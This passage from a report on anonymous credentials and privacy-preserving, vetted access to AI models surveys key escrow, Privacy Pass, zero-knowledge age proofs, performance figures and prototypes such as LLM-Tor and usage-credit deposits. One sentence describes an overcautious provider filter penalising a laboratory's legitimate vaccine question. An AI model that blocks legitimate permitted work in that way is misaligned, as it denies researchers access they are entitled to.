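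One way to narrow the trustees' power is *message-dependent opening*, a kind of group signature that Sakai and colleagues proposed and Libert and Joye developed further. The opener can identify the signer of a message only after a second authority releases a key for that message. Questions to a model are nearly all different, so the second authority would probably have to release keys for categories of questions, such as those about making a virus more infectious. The maker would have to label each question before the customer signed it, and releasing the key for a category would let the opener identify every laboratory that had asked about the subject.

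### The case against opening keys

In the 1990s the American government wanted access to spare keys for encrypted messages. *Failsafe Key Escrow* (Kilian and Leighton, 1994) discussed a version the government had licensed, in which trustees could rebuild a user's key on a court order. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) examined the technical risks of such plans. Its 1998 edition, quoted in Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*, found the costs and risks "very substantial" and put the burden of proof on the plans' supporters. A 2015 sequel, quoted in Statewatch's *Keys Under Doormats*, urged legislators to reject any proposal for government access that lacked a concrete technical design.

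The same objections apply to keys that open identities. A government can compel whoever holds the key, and in the Chinese system no technical control would block an improper order. He and colleagues also warn that an authority created to trace serious criminals may extend its tracing to administrative offences, civil disputes and routine surveillance. A thief who steals a single opening key can open past showings as well as future ones. If four hundred laboratories each made 1,000 showings a day and the maker stored them all, one stolen key would open 146 million showings from a single year.

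Kilian and Petrank admitted that an escrow agent almost inevitably makes a system less secure, but they saw an important difference between escrowing names and escrowing message keys. Many services would otherwise demand the customer's name at the start, so an encrypted name can increase privacy. The provider must also ask for each name to be decrypted, whereas message escrow was meant to work without the consent of either person in the conversation. The first point is a good one when the alternative is a passport scan, but much weaker when the provider would have accepted an anonymous credential with a blocklist. The second is weakened because a government can order the provider to ask.

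Requiring several trustees to cooperate makes theft harder, as well as compulsion if they are in different countries. Jarecki and Shmatikov (2004), in *Handcuffing Big Brother*, went further with a scheme that keeps transactions anonymous even if the escrow agent is corrupt. The agent can still find a named person's transactions in response to a subpoena. That would help a court that already suspected a particular laboratory, but not a court that had only a dangerous question and needed to learn who asked it.

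Time limits work best when trustees destroy keys. Camenisch and Shoup's method can attach a label, such as an expiry date, to each encrypted identity. Nobody can trick an honest authority into decrypting the identity under a different label, but a dishonest authority can ignore the date. If the trustees created a new key every month and destroyed each one after six months, a later thief or government could not decrypt identities encrypted under the destroyed keys, provided nobody had kept copies of those keys.

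A laboratory told that it had been identified could challenge the decision, at least afterwards. China's system does not notify the person traced. Neither agency could do so, because each sees only its own step and does not know that anyone has been identified. He and colleagues recommend an independent oversight body, tracing powers that expire unless renewed, and published totals. Trustees could also refuse to cooperate unless the court set a date for telling the laboratory that was late enough to protect the investigation.

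## Deployed systems and measured performance

Anonymous credentials already run on a very large number of phones and websites. Widely used systems have no opening key, and a cheat usually gains little from them, such as getting a program past a puzzle meant for humans or buying cigarettes as a teenager. Engineers have measured the speed and cost of these systems well, but it is much harder to learn from them how well a credential would stop somebody determined to reach a restricted model.

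### Idemix and U-Prove

IBM and Microsoft both had working software by about 2010. IBM's Idemix used Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's signatures, so one credential could support any number of unlinkable showings. Microsoft's U-Prove, designed by the cryptographer Stefan Brands, needed a new token for each unlinkable showing. The European research project ABC4Trust tried both systems with students at the University of Patras in Greece, who rated their courses anonymously, and with pupils at a Swedish school, who logged in to the school's online services. The trials worked, but few people used either system afterwards.

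*Integrating an Anonymous-Credential-based Solution to Hardware* (2024) attributes the failure of large digital identity schemes mainly to citizens not wanting to buy a device just to look after their cryptographic keys. In *Anonymous age verification*, Neuhaus (2026) recalls an EU project that tried to turn P2ABC, a research library for anonymous credentials, into a usable product. The library had about a thousand classes and hundreds of thousands of lines of code, which made it very difficult to audit, and the project failed.

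Most people now carry a phone with a secure chip that stores passkeys, but the chip signs with ECDSA, the elliptic-curve method that governments also commonly use for digital documents. It can't do the calculations that Idemix or BBS would need to lock a credential to the phone. *Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones* (Celi, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem directly. Google and Microsoft avoided it by leaving the documents and chips unchanged and proving statements about ECDSA signatures.

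### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass is the most widely deployed system and one of the simplest. It grew out of efforts to spare people CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. The IETF published it as a set of standards in 2024. Cloudflare, Apple, Google, and the Microsoft Edge and Brave browsers all use some version, so the software has probably reached billions of people. However, we can't infer how many tokens people use from the number of devices that support them.

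A token proves only that an issuer approved its holder. In the standard arrangement, one organisation (the *attester*) vouches for the customer, the issuer signs a token, and the website checks it. In Apple's version, Apple is the attester and can confirm that a request comes from a genuine device. Cloudflare suggests that an AI company could be the attester for its agents, giving each logged-in user a fixed number of tokens to use on other companies' websites. The AI company would have a reason to be strict, because an issuer could stop trusting an attester that handed out too many tokens.

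The standards allow two kinds of token. One uses blind RSA signatures, which any website can check with a public key. The other uses a *verifiable oblivious pseudorandom function* (VOPRF), in which the issuer applies its secret key to a disguised number, and only someone with the same key can check the result. VOPRF tokens are faster but, like keyed-verification credentials, they suit an issuer that also runs the service.

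Cloudflare measured both kinds in October 2025 alongside the newer rate-limited designs, ARC and Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), although it did not name its test machine. From its figures one can work out how much computing a server needs to issue and then check 1,000 uses:

| Design | Server time for 1,000 uses |
|---|---|
| VOPRF tokens | 0.16 seconds |
| ARC | 0.74 seconds |
| ACT | 1.8 seconds |
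| Blind RSA tokens | 2.7 seconds |

With blind RSA, signing a token takes 2.69 milliseconds and checking it takes 0.037 milliseconds. With ARC, the server signs once, in 1.35 milliseconds, and does the remaining work when the customer shows the credential. Issuing a thousand blind RSA tokens requires about 500 kilobytes of messages, while issuing an ARC credential good for a thousand showings requires less than one kilobyte. These overheads would all be minor for a company that answers questions with a large AI model.

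### Paying customers without a usage history

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is the deployed system closest to anonymous access to AI. When a request to Apple's assistant features is too demanding for a phone, the phone sends it to these Apple servers. Each request carries a single-use credential that Apple has signed blind, so Apple can verify that an eligible device sent the request but cannot tell from the credential whose device it was. The request also travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address from Apple.

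Apple therefore gives up the ability to link an account to a question, as the virus laboratory wants the maker of its model to do. Apple also designed its servers to keep nothing after they answer and to prevent even its own staff from reading requests, which is further than most model makers would go. A company worried about biological weapons would want to read some requests, so it could adopt the tokens without these other protections. The tokens would keep customers' names separate from their questions, but the company could still learn who customers were from what they asked.

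Kagi, a search engine that charges a subscription instead of showing advertisements, introduced Privacy Pass in February 2025. A subscriber's browser collects tokens while the subscriber is logged in, and later uses them to search without logging in. Kagi knows who pays and can refuse people who don't, but it can't tell from the tokens which subscriber made a search. It also can't apply saved preferences, such as a list of websites to leave out, without recognising the subscriber. An AI company would face the same problem with a chatbot's memory features.

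PrivateStorage, a file storage service, separates payment from use in much the same way. A customer pays by card, receives a voucher and exchanges it for a batch of tokens, according to *How Anonymous Credentials Redefine Digital Access* by Least Authority, the company that makes the service. Least Authority adds that usage logs are less of a liability for the provider when they contain no personal information. This is attractive to an AI company that would otherwise hold every customer's questions under a verified name, though it matters less if customers type their names into the questions.

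All three services issue credentials to customers they have already dealt with, so none relies on an outside issuer's judgement. If a company makes a mistake, it gives away at most some searches, storage or computing.

### Google's proofs of age

Google's Longfellow system works with documents signed by others. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024) describes the proof it uses. The holder proves that an issuer signed a mobile document, that the document is in date, that the phone holding the matching key took part, and that one attribute has a certain value, such as "yes" for being over 18. The shop or website learns the issuer and that one value.

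In their 2025 talk *ZK Credentials from ECDSA*, Frigo and shelat listed the design limits as about one megabyte of code and data and less than half a gigabyte of memory. They also ruled out a *trusted setup*, a procedure that some proof systems need before anyone can use them, because they thought that getting the world's issuers and websites to agree on one would be difficult or impossible. A trusted setup produces public parameters from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Organisers therefore spread the task among many participants, at least one of whom must be honest. In a message that Hamilton quotes on a web standards mailing list, Google's team recalled that earlier attempts to prove things about existing documents had taken minutes.

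Google made the software public in July 2025 (Stapelberg, 2025, *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*). The same month, it named its first national partner for age checks in Europe, the German savings banks known as Sparkassen. According to *We are announcing Sparkasse as our first national credential partner* (Stapelberg, 2025), the 343 Sparkassen have more than 50 million customers.

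The service opened to Sparkasse customers across Germany on 2 December 2026. A customer creates a proof of age through online banking and stores it in Google Wallet, an app for cards and documents (Hesse, 2026, *Google Wallet*). A merchant learns that the customer is at least 18 but not their birth date. So far Google has named one online shop, raucherpause.de, which is testing the proofs, and says that other shops, apps and websites will follow in the coming months. The 50 million customers are therefore potential users, and the number of actual users may still be very small.

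The arrangement covers only age, but it has most of the parts of an anonymous customer check. A bank, which already has to identify its customers, signs one fact about them. A company that has never seen their documents relies on that signature, and the bank takes no part when the customer presents it. A bank that can sign "over 18" could also sign other facts it has checked, if it had a reason to.

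PPC Land's *Google Wallet gets EU digital IDs age credential and direct checkout* also lists launches of official documents in Google Wallet in Brazil, India, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Storing a document in the wallet does not guarantee that it is shown anonymously, because the same document format also allows an ordinary showing with salted hashes, which a website and the issuer can link.

### The European age app and identity wallet

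The European Commission presented its own age-verification app in April 2026. The seven pilot countries are Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain (Reuters, *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work*, 2026). A person proves their age once to an issuer approved by their country, such as a bank or a post office. The app then gives websites a yes-or-no answer. The Commission has asked all 27 member states to offer the app by the end of 2026, either separately or inside a national wallet (Ververis, *O que é preciso saber sobre a App de Verificação de idade*, 2026). In September, it proposed a law on children's use of social media that would rely on the app and cover 450 million people.

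Each proof from the app works only once, so two websites cannot match a visitor by comparing proofs. An issuer that signs single-use proofs in the ordinary way could still recognise one if a website passed it on. Reuters reports that the issuer is not told where a person uses a proof, so it cannot link people to the websites they visit as long as the issuer and the websites follow the rules.

The EU Digital Identity Wallet will let people and businesses store identity cards, driving licences, education records and other documents. Countries had until 24 December 2026 to offer one, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 would be late. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that by December a senior Latvian official thought practically no country would be on time and expected wallets in the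 first half of 2027. The Commission was still working on the rules for certifying them.

The wallet's showings can also be linked by default. Lagos (2026), in *Measuring the Performance of Candidate Verifiable Credential Schemes*, notes that the current prototypes use SD-JWT, a web format that uses salted hashes, and so fall short of the unlinkability that EU rules call for. BBS signatures or proofs like Google's and Microsoft's would provide it.

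Public code and outside audits help find mistakes before attackers do. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Google's Longfellow software in 2025 and found high-severity flaws, which Google has corrected, according to *Crescent Longfellow showdown* (2025), a comparison written with the Swiss digital identity in mind. The European app's developers planned to have Google's and Apple's services confirm that each phone and its copy of the app were genuine. In *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a member of the public urged them to abandon the plan. This check makes it harder to run a doctored app that copies credentials, but it gives two American companies a say in which phones Europeans can use to prove their age.

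### How fast the proofs are

The table below compares one showing in each system. Frigo and shelat measured BBS+ (a close relative of BBS) and Longfellow on a phone. Kaviani and Setty (2026) measured Longfellow again, along with two Microsoft systems, the newer Vega and the older Crescent. Cloudflare's figures cover ARC and ACT.

| System | Device | Proving | Proof size | Verifying | Trusted setup |
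|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBS+ | Desktop-type processor | 10.2 ms | about 3.4 kB (calculated) | 8 ms | No |
| Longfellow | Pixel 6 Pro phone | 1,170 ms | about 300 kB | 680 ms | No |
| Longfellow | Cloud machine, 1 thread | 501 ms | 325 kB | 244 ms | No |
| Vega | Cloud machine, 1 thread | 237 ms | 108 kB | 57 ms | No |
| Vega | Cloud machine, 16 threads | 92 ms | 108 kB | 23 ms | No |
| Crescent | Cloud machine, 16 threads | 182 ms | 16 kB | 89 ms | Yes |
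| ARC | Not named | 0.74 ms | 0.3 kB | 0.74 ms | No |
| ACT | Not named | 1.7 ms | 1.9 kB | 1.8 ms | No |

The rows cover different kinds of proof. In the BBS+ test, the holder revealed three of a credential's 100 attributes, but the test left out the expiry date and the link to a device. The BBS+ proof size comes from the formula in the current draft standard. Longfellow and Vega check the signature, the expiry date, the person's age and the key in the device. ARC and ACT prove only that the customer has some allowance left, and the provider must have the issuer's secret key.

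The devices differ as well. Microsoft's *Vega*, a post for a general audience, gives a time of 92 milliseconds on "a commodity client device". The paper's tests ran on a virtual server in Microsoft's cloud with 16 processors and 64 gigabytes of memory, using a program in place of the phone's secure chip. With one processor thread, the proof took 237 milliseconds, about half as long as Longfellow on the same machine. Vega also needed up to 562 megabytes of memory, slightly more than the limit Google set for itself. A recent phone could probably manage this, but it would take a measurement on a phone to be sure.

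Longfellow's own figures suggest that phones are nearly as fast as desktops. Frigo and shelat measured 1.17 seconds on the Pixel and 1.15 seconds on a desktop-type processor. Kaviani and Setty's lower figure comes from a newer machine and a somewhat shorter document.

Vega is fast partly because it does some of the work in advance. The document and the issuer's signature stay the same from one showing to the next, while the date and the provider's random value change. The phone prepares the unchanging part once, which takes 390 milliseconds on one thread, and disguises it differently each time so that providers cannot link the showings. Crescent does the same, but its preparation takes about 26 seconds and its key takes up 710 megabytes. Crescent would also need a new trusted setup whenever its designers changed the statement to be proved or fixed a bug in it.

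Hashing the document takes up most of the remaining time. Frigo and shelat needed only about 60 milliseconds to prove that they had a valid ECDSA signature. To test the effect of document format, they designed a credential of 183 bytes, instead of more than 2,000, which cut the proof time on the phone from 1.17 seconds to 0.47. A biosafety authority starting from scratch could choose a short format and get most of this improvement without new mathematics.

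Speeds have also improved quickly. In November 2025, Kaviani and Setty (2025) reported 212 milliseconds for the first version of Vega. The following May, they published a figure less than half that. Lagos found that BBS speeds often varied tenfold between implementations and devices, but the best unlinkable version still took only about 1.5 seconds on a smartwatch.

### Whether cost is still an obstacle

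If a company with as many users as ChatGPT checked a billion showings a day, ARC, at 0.74 milliseconds per check, would keep about nine processor cores busy around the clock. BBS+ would need about 90 cores and Vega about 660, based on the single-thread figure. Longfellow would need about 2,800, and the company would receive 325 terabytes of proofs a day. Even that would cost little compared with the chips that run the models, and the company could reduce the cost by asking for one proof per session instead of one per question. The four hundred laboratories, at 1,000 showings a day each, would need little more than one core, even with Longfellow.

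The computation required is therefore no longer a good reason to collect passport scans instead. The remaining expense is mostly staff. *Crescent Longfellow showdown* rates the expertise needed to work with Longfellow as very high and finds no easy way to adapt it to new documents or new statements. An issuer must also run a signing service, help people who lose their phones and decide which devices to trust, and the timings exclude this work.

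### From age to a licence

Most statements that people now prove at scale are simple: that a device is genuine, that a customer has paid, or that a person is over 18. Laws create much of the demand for age proofs. Barnett (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets* that about half of American states have some kind of age-verification law for the internet. Barnett does not think that zero-knowledge proofs solve the problems with those laws. No comparable demand yet exists for anonymous proofs that a laboratory is licensed.

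Proving that someone holds a licence would take hardly any more computation than proving their age. Longfellow's program takes an attribute's name and value and checks that the signed document contains them. If the biosafety authority issued its licences in the same format as mobile driving licences, with an entry such as "safety level three or above: yes", a slightly altered version of the program could check them. Microsoft already lists professional status among its intended uses for Vega, such as letting an AI agent prove that the person it works for is a doctor.

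Someone who is over 18 stays over 18, so a proof of age hardly ever needs to be withdrawn because it is no longer true. A laboratory, however, can lose its licence on any day. Frigo and shelat say that their system could check for withdrawn documents with standard methods, but they left the measurements for later work. The simplest Privacy Pass tokens cannot be withdrawn individually. Age checks and CAPTCHAs have therefore given designers little experience with withdrawal, the part of the system that a licence would depend on most.

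Proving a clean sanctions record is further from deployment. Someone has to compare the customer's name with a list that a government may change overnight, allowing for other spellings and other people with the same name. A phone can't do this reliably inside a proof. A bank could do it and sign the date of its latest check, and the customer could then prove that the date was recent. This proof would take little computation, since it only compares two dates, but the bank would have to repeat the check and issue a new credential every time the list changed. It would also be vouching for the customer to companies it had never dealt with.

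The age systems are designed for one person holding a credential on one phone. Twenty scientists might use the laboratory's account, and some of their questions might come from a program running on a server overnight. The authority could issue a credential to each scientist's phone and cancel it when that scientist left. Or it could issue a single credential to a security chip in the laboratory's server, which would be easier to manage but would let anyone with access to the server ask questions as the laboratory.

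### Determined attackers

A fifteen-year-old who wants cigarettes can borrow an older brother's phone. The shop will see a valid proof and the bank will see nothing. Nobody would report this as a security flaw, and the shop can't count how often it happens. Operators of the other deployments can likewise count the showings they accept, but not how many came from stolen credentials. A low number of reported frauds is therefore weak evidence that few have occurred.

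Attackers also try harder when the reward is larger. Few people would spend months trying to get a free search or skip a CAPTCHA. A foreign intelligence service that wanted a model with few safeguards could afford to buy a hundred phones and look for one with a chip whose key it could extract, or to bribe a clerk at the biosafety authority. It could also search the proving software for a mistake like those Trail of Bits found. The right kind of mistake would let it produce proofs for a nonexistent laboratory, and the model's maker would have no document or name to investigate later.

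Researchers would learn little about such an attacker from ten more years of age checks. A model maker could learn more in a few months by issuing test credentials for a restricted service and paying skilled teams to steal, rent or forge them. It would know which credentials the teams started with, so it could count successful attacks that an ordinary operator would miss.

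## Prototypes for anonymous access to AI models

Companies that make the leading AI models often require customers to register under their real identities to use every feature, according to *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026). Several small projects offer, or propose to offer, the same models to people they can't identify. Some buy access from the model's maker and pass it on, while others have only specified a system that the maker could run itself. All of them can check that a customer has paid, or at least holds a valid ticket, but none checks that the customer is a licensed laboratory, so a company could not yet use them to decide who gets a restricted model.

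### Tickets for short-lived keys

The Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat* is a chat program, similar to ChatGPT, that runs in the user's browser. Two doctoral students, Ken Liu at Stanford and Erik Chi at the University of Michigan, created it. The server software, which the Open Anonymity Project calls a *station*, gives out access in four steps:

1. The browser obtains tickets, which an issuer signs blind.
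2. When the user starts a chat, the browser sends tickets to the station.
3. The station checks the signatures and creates a temporary access key under its own account at OpenRouter, a company that resells many AI companies' models.
4. The browser sends the user's questions to OpenRouter with that key, and OpenRouter forwards them to the model's maker.

The questions do not pass through the station. Liu explained in *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Brave Technologist, that a middle layer able to read prompts and answers would become a new place where everyone's information piled up.

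Each chat gets a new key, so OpenRouter and the model's maker can read everything and link the questions within a chat, but they cannot use the keys to link two chats. Liu distinguishes questions that are sensitive only because of who asks them from questions that identify the asker. Many people might ask where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, so an anonymous key protects them well, but it does little for someone who uploads a CV and then begins a therapy session.

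The station owns the OpenRouter account, so it could also cheat by changing the account's privacy settings or handing out a key from a different account. The project therefore runs a verifier inside a protected area of an AMD processor. The verifier uses OpenRouter's own interface to check the settings and who owns the keys. The Open Anonymity Project concludes that users don't need to trust any component it operates. They must still trust AMD's protection, OpenRouter's answers and the program in their browser, although anyone can inspect the project's code. Pham and colleagues are more cautious about such services in general, and treat the proxy as a party that users have to trust without formal proof.

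Network addresses are another weak point. If a browser collects tickets and later redeems them from the same home connection, the issuer and the station could match the two visits by address without breaking the blind signature. OpenRouter could also see the address when the browser connects to it directly. Users who want to prevent this need a relay such as Tor.

At the time of the interview, a university was paying for the models, and Liu expected to have to set up payments eventually. The project had shown that blind tickets work with commercial models, but not yet that people would pay for the service. It also has no good way to exclude one dangerous user, because the model's maker sees only the station's account, and blocking that account would shut out everyone who uses the station.

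prince776's *LLM-Tor*, a similar service with published code, handles payments and abuse differently. A customer buys credits under a known identity, receives blind-signed tokens, and spends them over the Tor network. LLM-Tor's own server checks each prompt with a moderation service and forwards it to the model's maker. Every request also carries two longer-lived tokens, one issued once per account and one issued monthly. Together they act as a pseudonym, which the operator can block without learning whose it is. But they link all of a customer's requests, so one prompt that reveals the customer's identity could expose the rest of their history.

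### Two designs from 2024

*A Practical and Privacy-Preserving Framework for Real-World Large Language Model Services* (Mao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies issue anonymous tokens themselves, using partially blind signatures. The public part of a token could state the month a subscriber has paid for, but the company could not match a request to a sale. The design has one mode for subscriptions and another for customers who pay per request.

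Subscriptions create a problem that single requests do not, because an anonymous subscriber could share access with many other people. *Anon-Pass*, an earlier system by Lee, Dunn and colleagues, limited this by allowing each account only one use at a time, without letting the provider link a subscriber's actions. A company would have to choose how strictly to apply such a rule, since an honest subscriber may want to use a laptop and a phone at the same time.

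*ProxyGPT* (2024) needs no cooperation from the AI company. Volunteers submit users' questions through their own chatbot accounts, and users pay them in anonymous digital cash. A dishonest volunteer could invent an answer, so users can audit whether it came from the chatbot. The prototype is slower than an ordinary chatbot.

The volunteers take on most of the risk. The chatbot company sees a volunteer's name and network address with somebody else's question, and lending out an account may break the company's terms of service. If the question concerned a weapon, the police would go to the volunteer first. The arrangement would also undermine vetting, since one approved biologist could relay questions for any number of unapproved people.

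### Usage credits with refunds

Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published the most detailed payment design, *ZK API Usage Credits*, in 2026. Charging an anonymous customer for an AI model is awkward because nobody knows the price of an answer until the model has finished writing it. In their design, the customer reserves the highest possible price and then receives a refund.

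The customer first picks a secret key k and pays a deposit D into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed rules. The contract adds a hash of k to a Merkle tree, a kind of accumulator built from hashes. The customer numbers their requests i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. With each request they send a serial number and a zero-knowledge proof that

- the hash of their key is in the tree,
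- the provider has signed refunds that add up to R, and
- (i + 1) · C_max ≤ D + R,

where C_max is the most that one request can cost. The provider learns neither i nor R. After answering, it signs a refund for the difference between C_max and the actual cost. Each request also contains a point on the line described earlier, so a customer who uses the same number for two different requests reveals k. Anyone who knows k can claim the deposit.

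Suppose D is $100, C_max is $0.50 and every answer actually costs $0.20. Without refunds, the customer can make 200 requests, because 200 × 0.50 = 100. They will have paid $100 for $40 worth of answers.

With refunds, each answer returns $0.30. If every refund arrives before the next request, the customer has 0.30 × (n − 1) in refunds when making request number n. The condition becomes

0.50 · n ≤ 100 + 0.30 · (n − 1),

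or 0.20 · n ≤ 99.70, so the customer can make 498 requests. These cost $99.60. The remaining $0.40 would pay for two more answers, but it is less than the $0.50 that the customer must reserve for each.

The customer can also send requests in parallel, up to the limit their refunds allow. They could begin with 200 at once, then send another 120 after receiving $60 in refunds. This matters for AI agents, which may use hundreds of tools for one task, as Buterin observes in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026).

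### A deposit the provider can destroy but not keep

A customer may follow the payment rules and still ask for instructions for building a weapon. Crapis and Buterin therefore add a second deposit, S. If the provider decides that a request broke its usage policy, it can have the contract *burn* S, or send it to an address from which nobody can recover it. The provider can't keep the money because it would then profit from accusing innocent customers.

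The provider has to publish the serial number of the offending request, and it may attach a reason or a hash of the evidence. Outsiders can then count how often the provider burns deposits, but they would find it much harder to judge whether each burning was fair, since a hash does not let them read the question. A provider with an overcautious filter would lose no money by burning the virus laboratory's deposit over a legitimate question about vaccines. The laboratory could hardly contest the decision without explaining its research and giving up its anonymity.

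The original specification also leaves a gap, because it has the contract burn the offender's deposit after receiving the serial number, but that number does not reveal which deposit to burn. The blocklist proofs described earlier might fill the gap if every customer had to prove, before recovering S, that none of the published serial numbers came from their key.

Even if the contract could find the right deposit, the penalty would deter poor customers more than rich ones. A student would hate to lose $1,000, but a foreign intelligence service could pay a new deposit under a new key every day. The policy deposit makes misuse cost money, but the provider still doesn't learn who the customer is or whether they will come back.

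### Objections from other developers

Crapis and Buterin published their design on a research forum, where other developers soon found weaknesses. A former engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, pointed out a serious weakness in an alternative version of the refunds. In that version, the customer keeps a single encrypted running total instead of a growing list of refund tickets. The provider cannot read the total, but adds each refund to it and signs the result.

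The provider could not read the encrypted total, but it could link each request to the one before, because the customer sent back exactly the encrypted value that the provider had signed after the previous request. The engineer's simulation recovered every customer's complete chain of requests from the provider's records.

To fix this, Crapis added a step that *rerandomises* the total, disguising it with a new random number before each request. The same total then looks different every time, and the customer proves in zero knowledge that it matches one the provider signed. Crapis also temporarily removed parallel requests from this version, because each request needs the updated total from the one before.

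The engineer also objected that a customer can't dispute a refund while staying anonymous. If an answer cost $0.20 and the provider claims that it cost $0.30, the customer would have to reveal their identity to complain. The provider also sees the length of each answer and how quickly the model produced it, which, like refunds, could help identify customers. The engineer suggested replacing refunds with flat prices for answers of up to 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). All requests in one class would then look alike for billing, and the provider would have nothing to misreport. The engineer estimated that customers would pay 20–40% more because they would not use their full allowance.

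Later in the thread *ZK API Usage Credits*, another participant thought the extra cost would be far higher. This participant had to reserve more than $5 for a request through OpenRouter, although the average request cost about a cent. With a $100 deposit, a $5 maximum per request and an actual cost of $0.01 per request, the formula allows 20 requests without refunds and 9,501 with them. Flat prices may suit short chats, but they are a poor fit for tasks that can take a model anywhere from a few seconds to an hour.

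Another objection was that the deposit could reveal who the customer is. Anyone can see payments into the contract on the blockchain, and the exchange that sold the customer the cryptocurrency may know their name. If somebody deposits $100 and a new anonymous customer starts asking questions a few minutes later, the two are probably the same person. One participant proposed hiding the amount and the depositor's identity behind another zero-knowledge proof.

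Customers might also exploit the rule against double spending to cheat the provider. Suppose a deposit covers 100 requests and the provider collects its earnings after every ten. A customer could make nine requests, reuse a number, and then claim the whole deposit with their own key before the provider collected anything. An earlier participant had suggested temporarily freezing the deposit so that the provider could file its claim. The objector doubted whether a mechanism designed to limit requests was a good way to pay for them.

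Several participants did not believe anyone would use the system. They argued that people who truly want privacy will run models on their own machines, and that hiding a name achieves little when the provider can read the prompts. One also thought that rules on customer checks and money laundering would prevent OpenAI from adopting it. Supporters replied that hardware able to run a leading model costs around $50,000, and that smaller, privacy-focused services could adopt the system first. One supporter also argued that the system would help even if a provider linked 80% of a customer's requests by their content and timing, because the other 20% would stay anonymous and might concern something completely different.

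Existing products and user requests offer only weak evidence about demand, and none of them indicates how many customers would switch to anonymous access. A team working with Zeko, a blockchain system, demonstrated most of the proposal, but not the rate limits or anonymous penalties. Another developer, who resells access to models from 13 providers, chose instead to recognise each customer's digital wallet, because customers wanted the service to remember them between requests. Owlrun's *Pay-per-prompt AI* accepts anonymous digital cash with each request, but users who close the browser tab without withdrawing their balance lose it. In *RSA Blind Signature Authorisations*, a user asked Venice, an AI service, to replace its login cookies with blind-signed tokens.

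Some anonymous payment systems don't need a blockchain. Chainbound's *Private API Credits* uses blind signatures and Privacy Pass. Schlesinger and Katz list credits for online services as a use for their Anonymous Credit Tokens, which let users receive change anonymously. A company could sell either by credit card, much as PrivateStorage sells its storage vouchers.

### Who sees what

The systems separate a customer's identity from their questions in different places.

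| System | Who sees the name or payment | Who sees the network address | Who sees the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Anonymity | The ticket issuer may know who received tickets; a university paid for the models | The station and OpenRouter, unless the user hides it | OpenRouter and the model's maker |
| LLM-Tor | LLM-Tor and its payment company | LLM-Tor at the sale; Tor hides it afterwards | LLM-Tor, the moderation service and the model's maker |
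| Mao and colleagues | The AI company, at the sale | The AI company, unless the user hides it | The AI company |
| ProxyGPT | The issuer of the digital cash may know the buyer | The chatbot company sees the volunteer's address | The volunteer and the chatbot company |
| Crapis and Buterin | Anyone can see the deposit; an exchange may know the name | The provider, unless the user hides it | The provider and any company it forwards to |

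The model's maker can read the prompt in every row, which it needs to do if it wants to refuse dangerous requests.

### From payment to vetting

*Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer part 2* explains that a Privacy Pass token shows only that its holder has a credential. Its value as evidence depends on how the issuer hands out tokens. The same cryptography can prove payment if a company sells tokens to anyone with a credit card, or approval if it gives them only to laboratories it has vetted.

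OpenAI could therefore vet the virus laboratory and sign its tickets with a key reserved for approved biologists. But the laboratory could give the tickets to someone else, and OpenAI could not cancel the unspent ones individually if the laboratory lost its licence.

This would not work through a station like Open Anonymity's without the model maker's help. The station checks the ticket, and the maker sees only a key from the station's account. If the ticket stated that the customer was a vetted biologist, the maker would have to take the station's word for it. OpenAI also forbids customers of its restricted cybersecurity programme from reselling their access.

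In Crapis and Buterin's system, the biosafety authority would first sign the laboratory's secret key k as part of a credential, without seeing the key. Each request would then have to prove three more things:

- the authority signed a credential that says "vetted biologist",
- the credential is still valid, and
- it contains the same key k as the deposit.

Without the last condition, an unapproved customer could combine their own deposit with a credential borrowed from a laboratory. The system already uses general zero-knowledge proofs, so developers could add these checks, though they would require some extra computation. Developers could instead let only approved laboratories make deposits, which would leave the proof for each request almost unchanged. But anyone watching the blockchain could then see which approved laboratories had paid, and the anonymity set would shrink from four hundred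 laboratories to those that had made a deposit.

A bank would again have to repeat its check and issue a new credential with a "not sanctioned" attribute whenever the sanctions list changed. One participant in the *ZK API Usage Credits* thread proposed a *proof of innocence*, which users could volunteer to show that they comply with regulations. Such proofs usually show that money did not come from a set of suspicious deposits. They can't replace a check of the person, because a sanctioned person could pass by using clean money. Another participant asked how a provider would handle the W-9, an American tax form that requires a name and a tax number. The design doesn't address that either.

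The closest known systems were built for other purposes. Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026) describes Relay, which proves a person's age anonymously and still lets Persona charge for each check. Its structure suits vetted access, because a company that has inspected someone's documents vouches for one fact about them, but that fact is their age rather than a licence. The πCreds prototype might be able to infer from a researcher's online accounts that they work in biology. Breckenridge and colleagues designed it only to issue credentials, and leave revocation and limits on use to other systems. Nobody is known to have combined either system with anonymous payment for AI, or to have built an anonymous "vetted biologist" or "not sanctioned" credential for access to a model.

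### What the leading AI companies have done

As of December 2026, no frontier laboratory is known to have adopted anonymous access of this kind or commented publicly on the proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown more interest in hiding what customers write. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, OpenAI's long-term plans include client-side encryption of ChatGPT messages, which would prevent even the company from reading them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* examines how protected processors could keep both a customer's data and the model confidential.

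These plans protect the contents of a conversation, but the customer may still have a named account. If a company combined them with anonymous tickets, it would not know who was asking or what they asked. It could still run an automatic filter inside the protected processor, though its staff could not review suspicious conversations as they can today.

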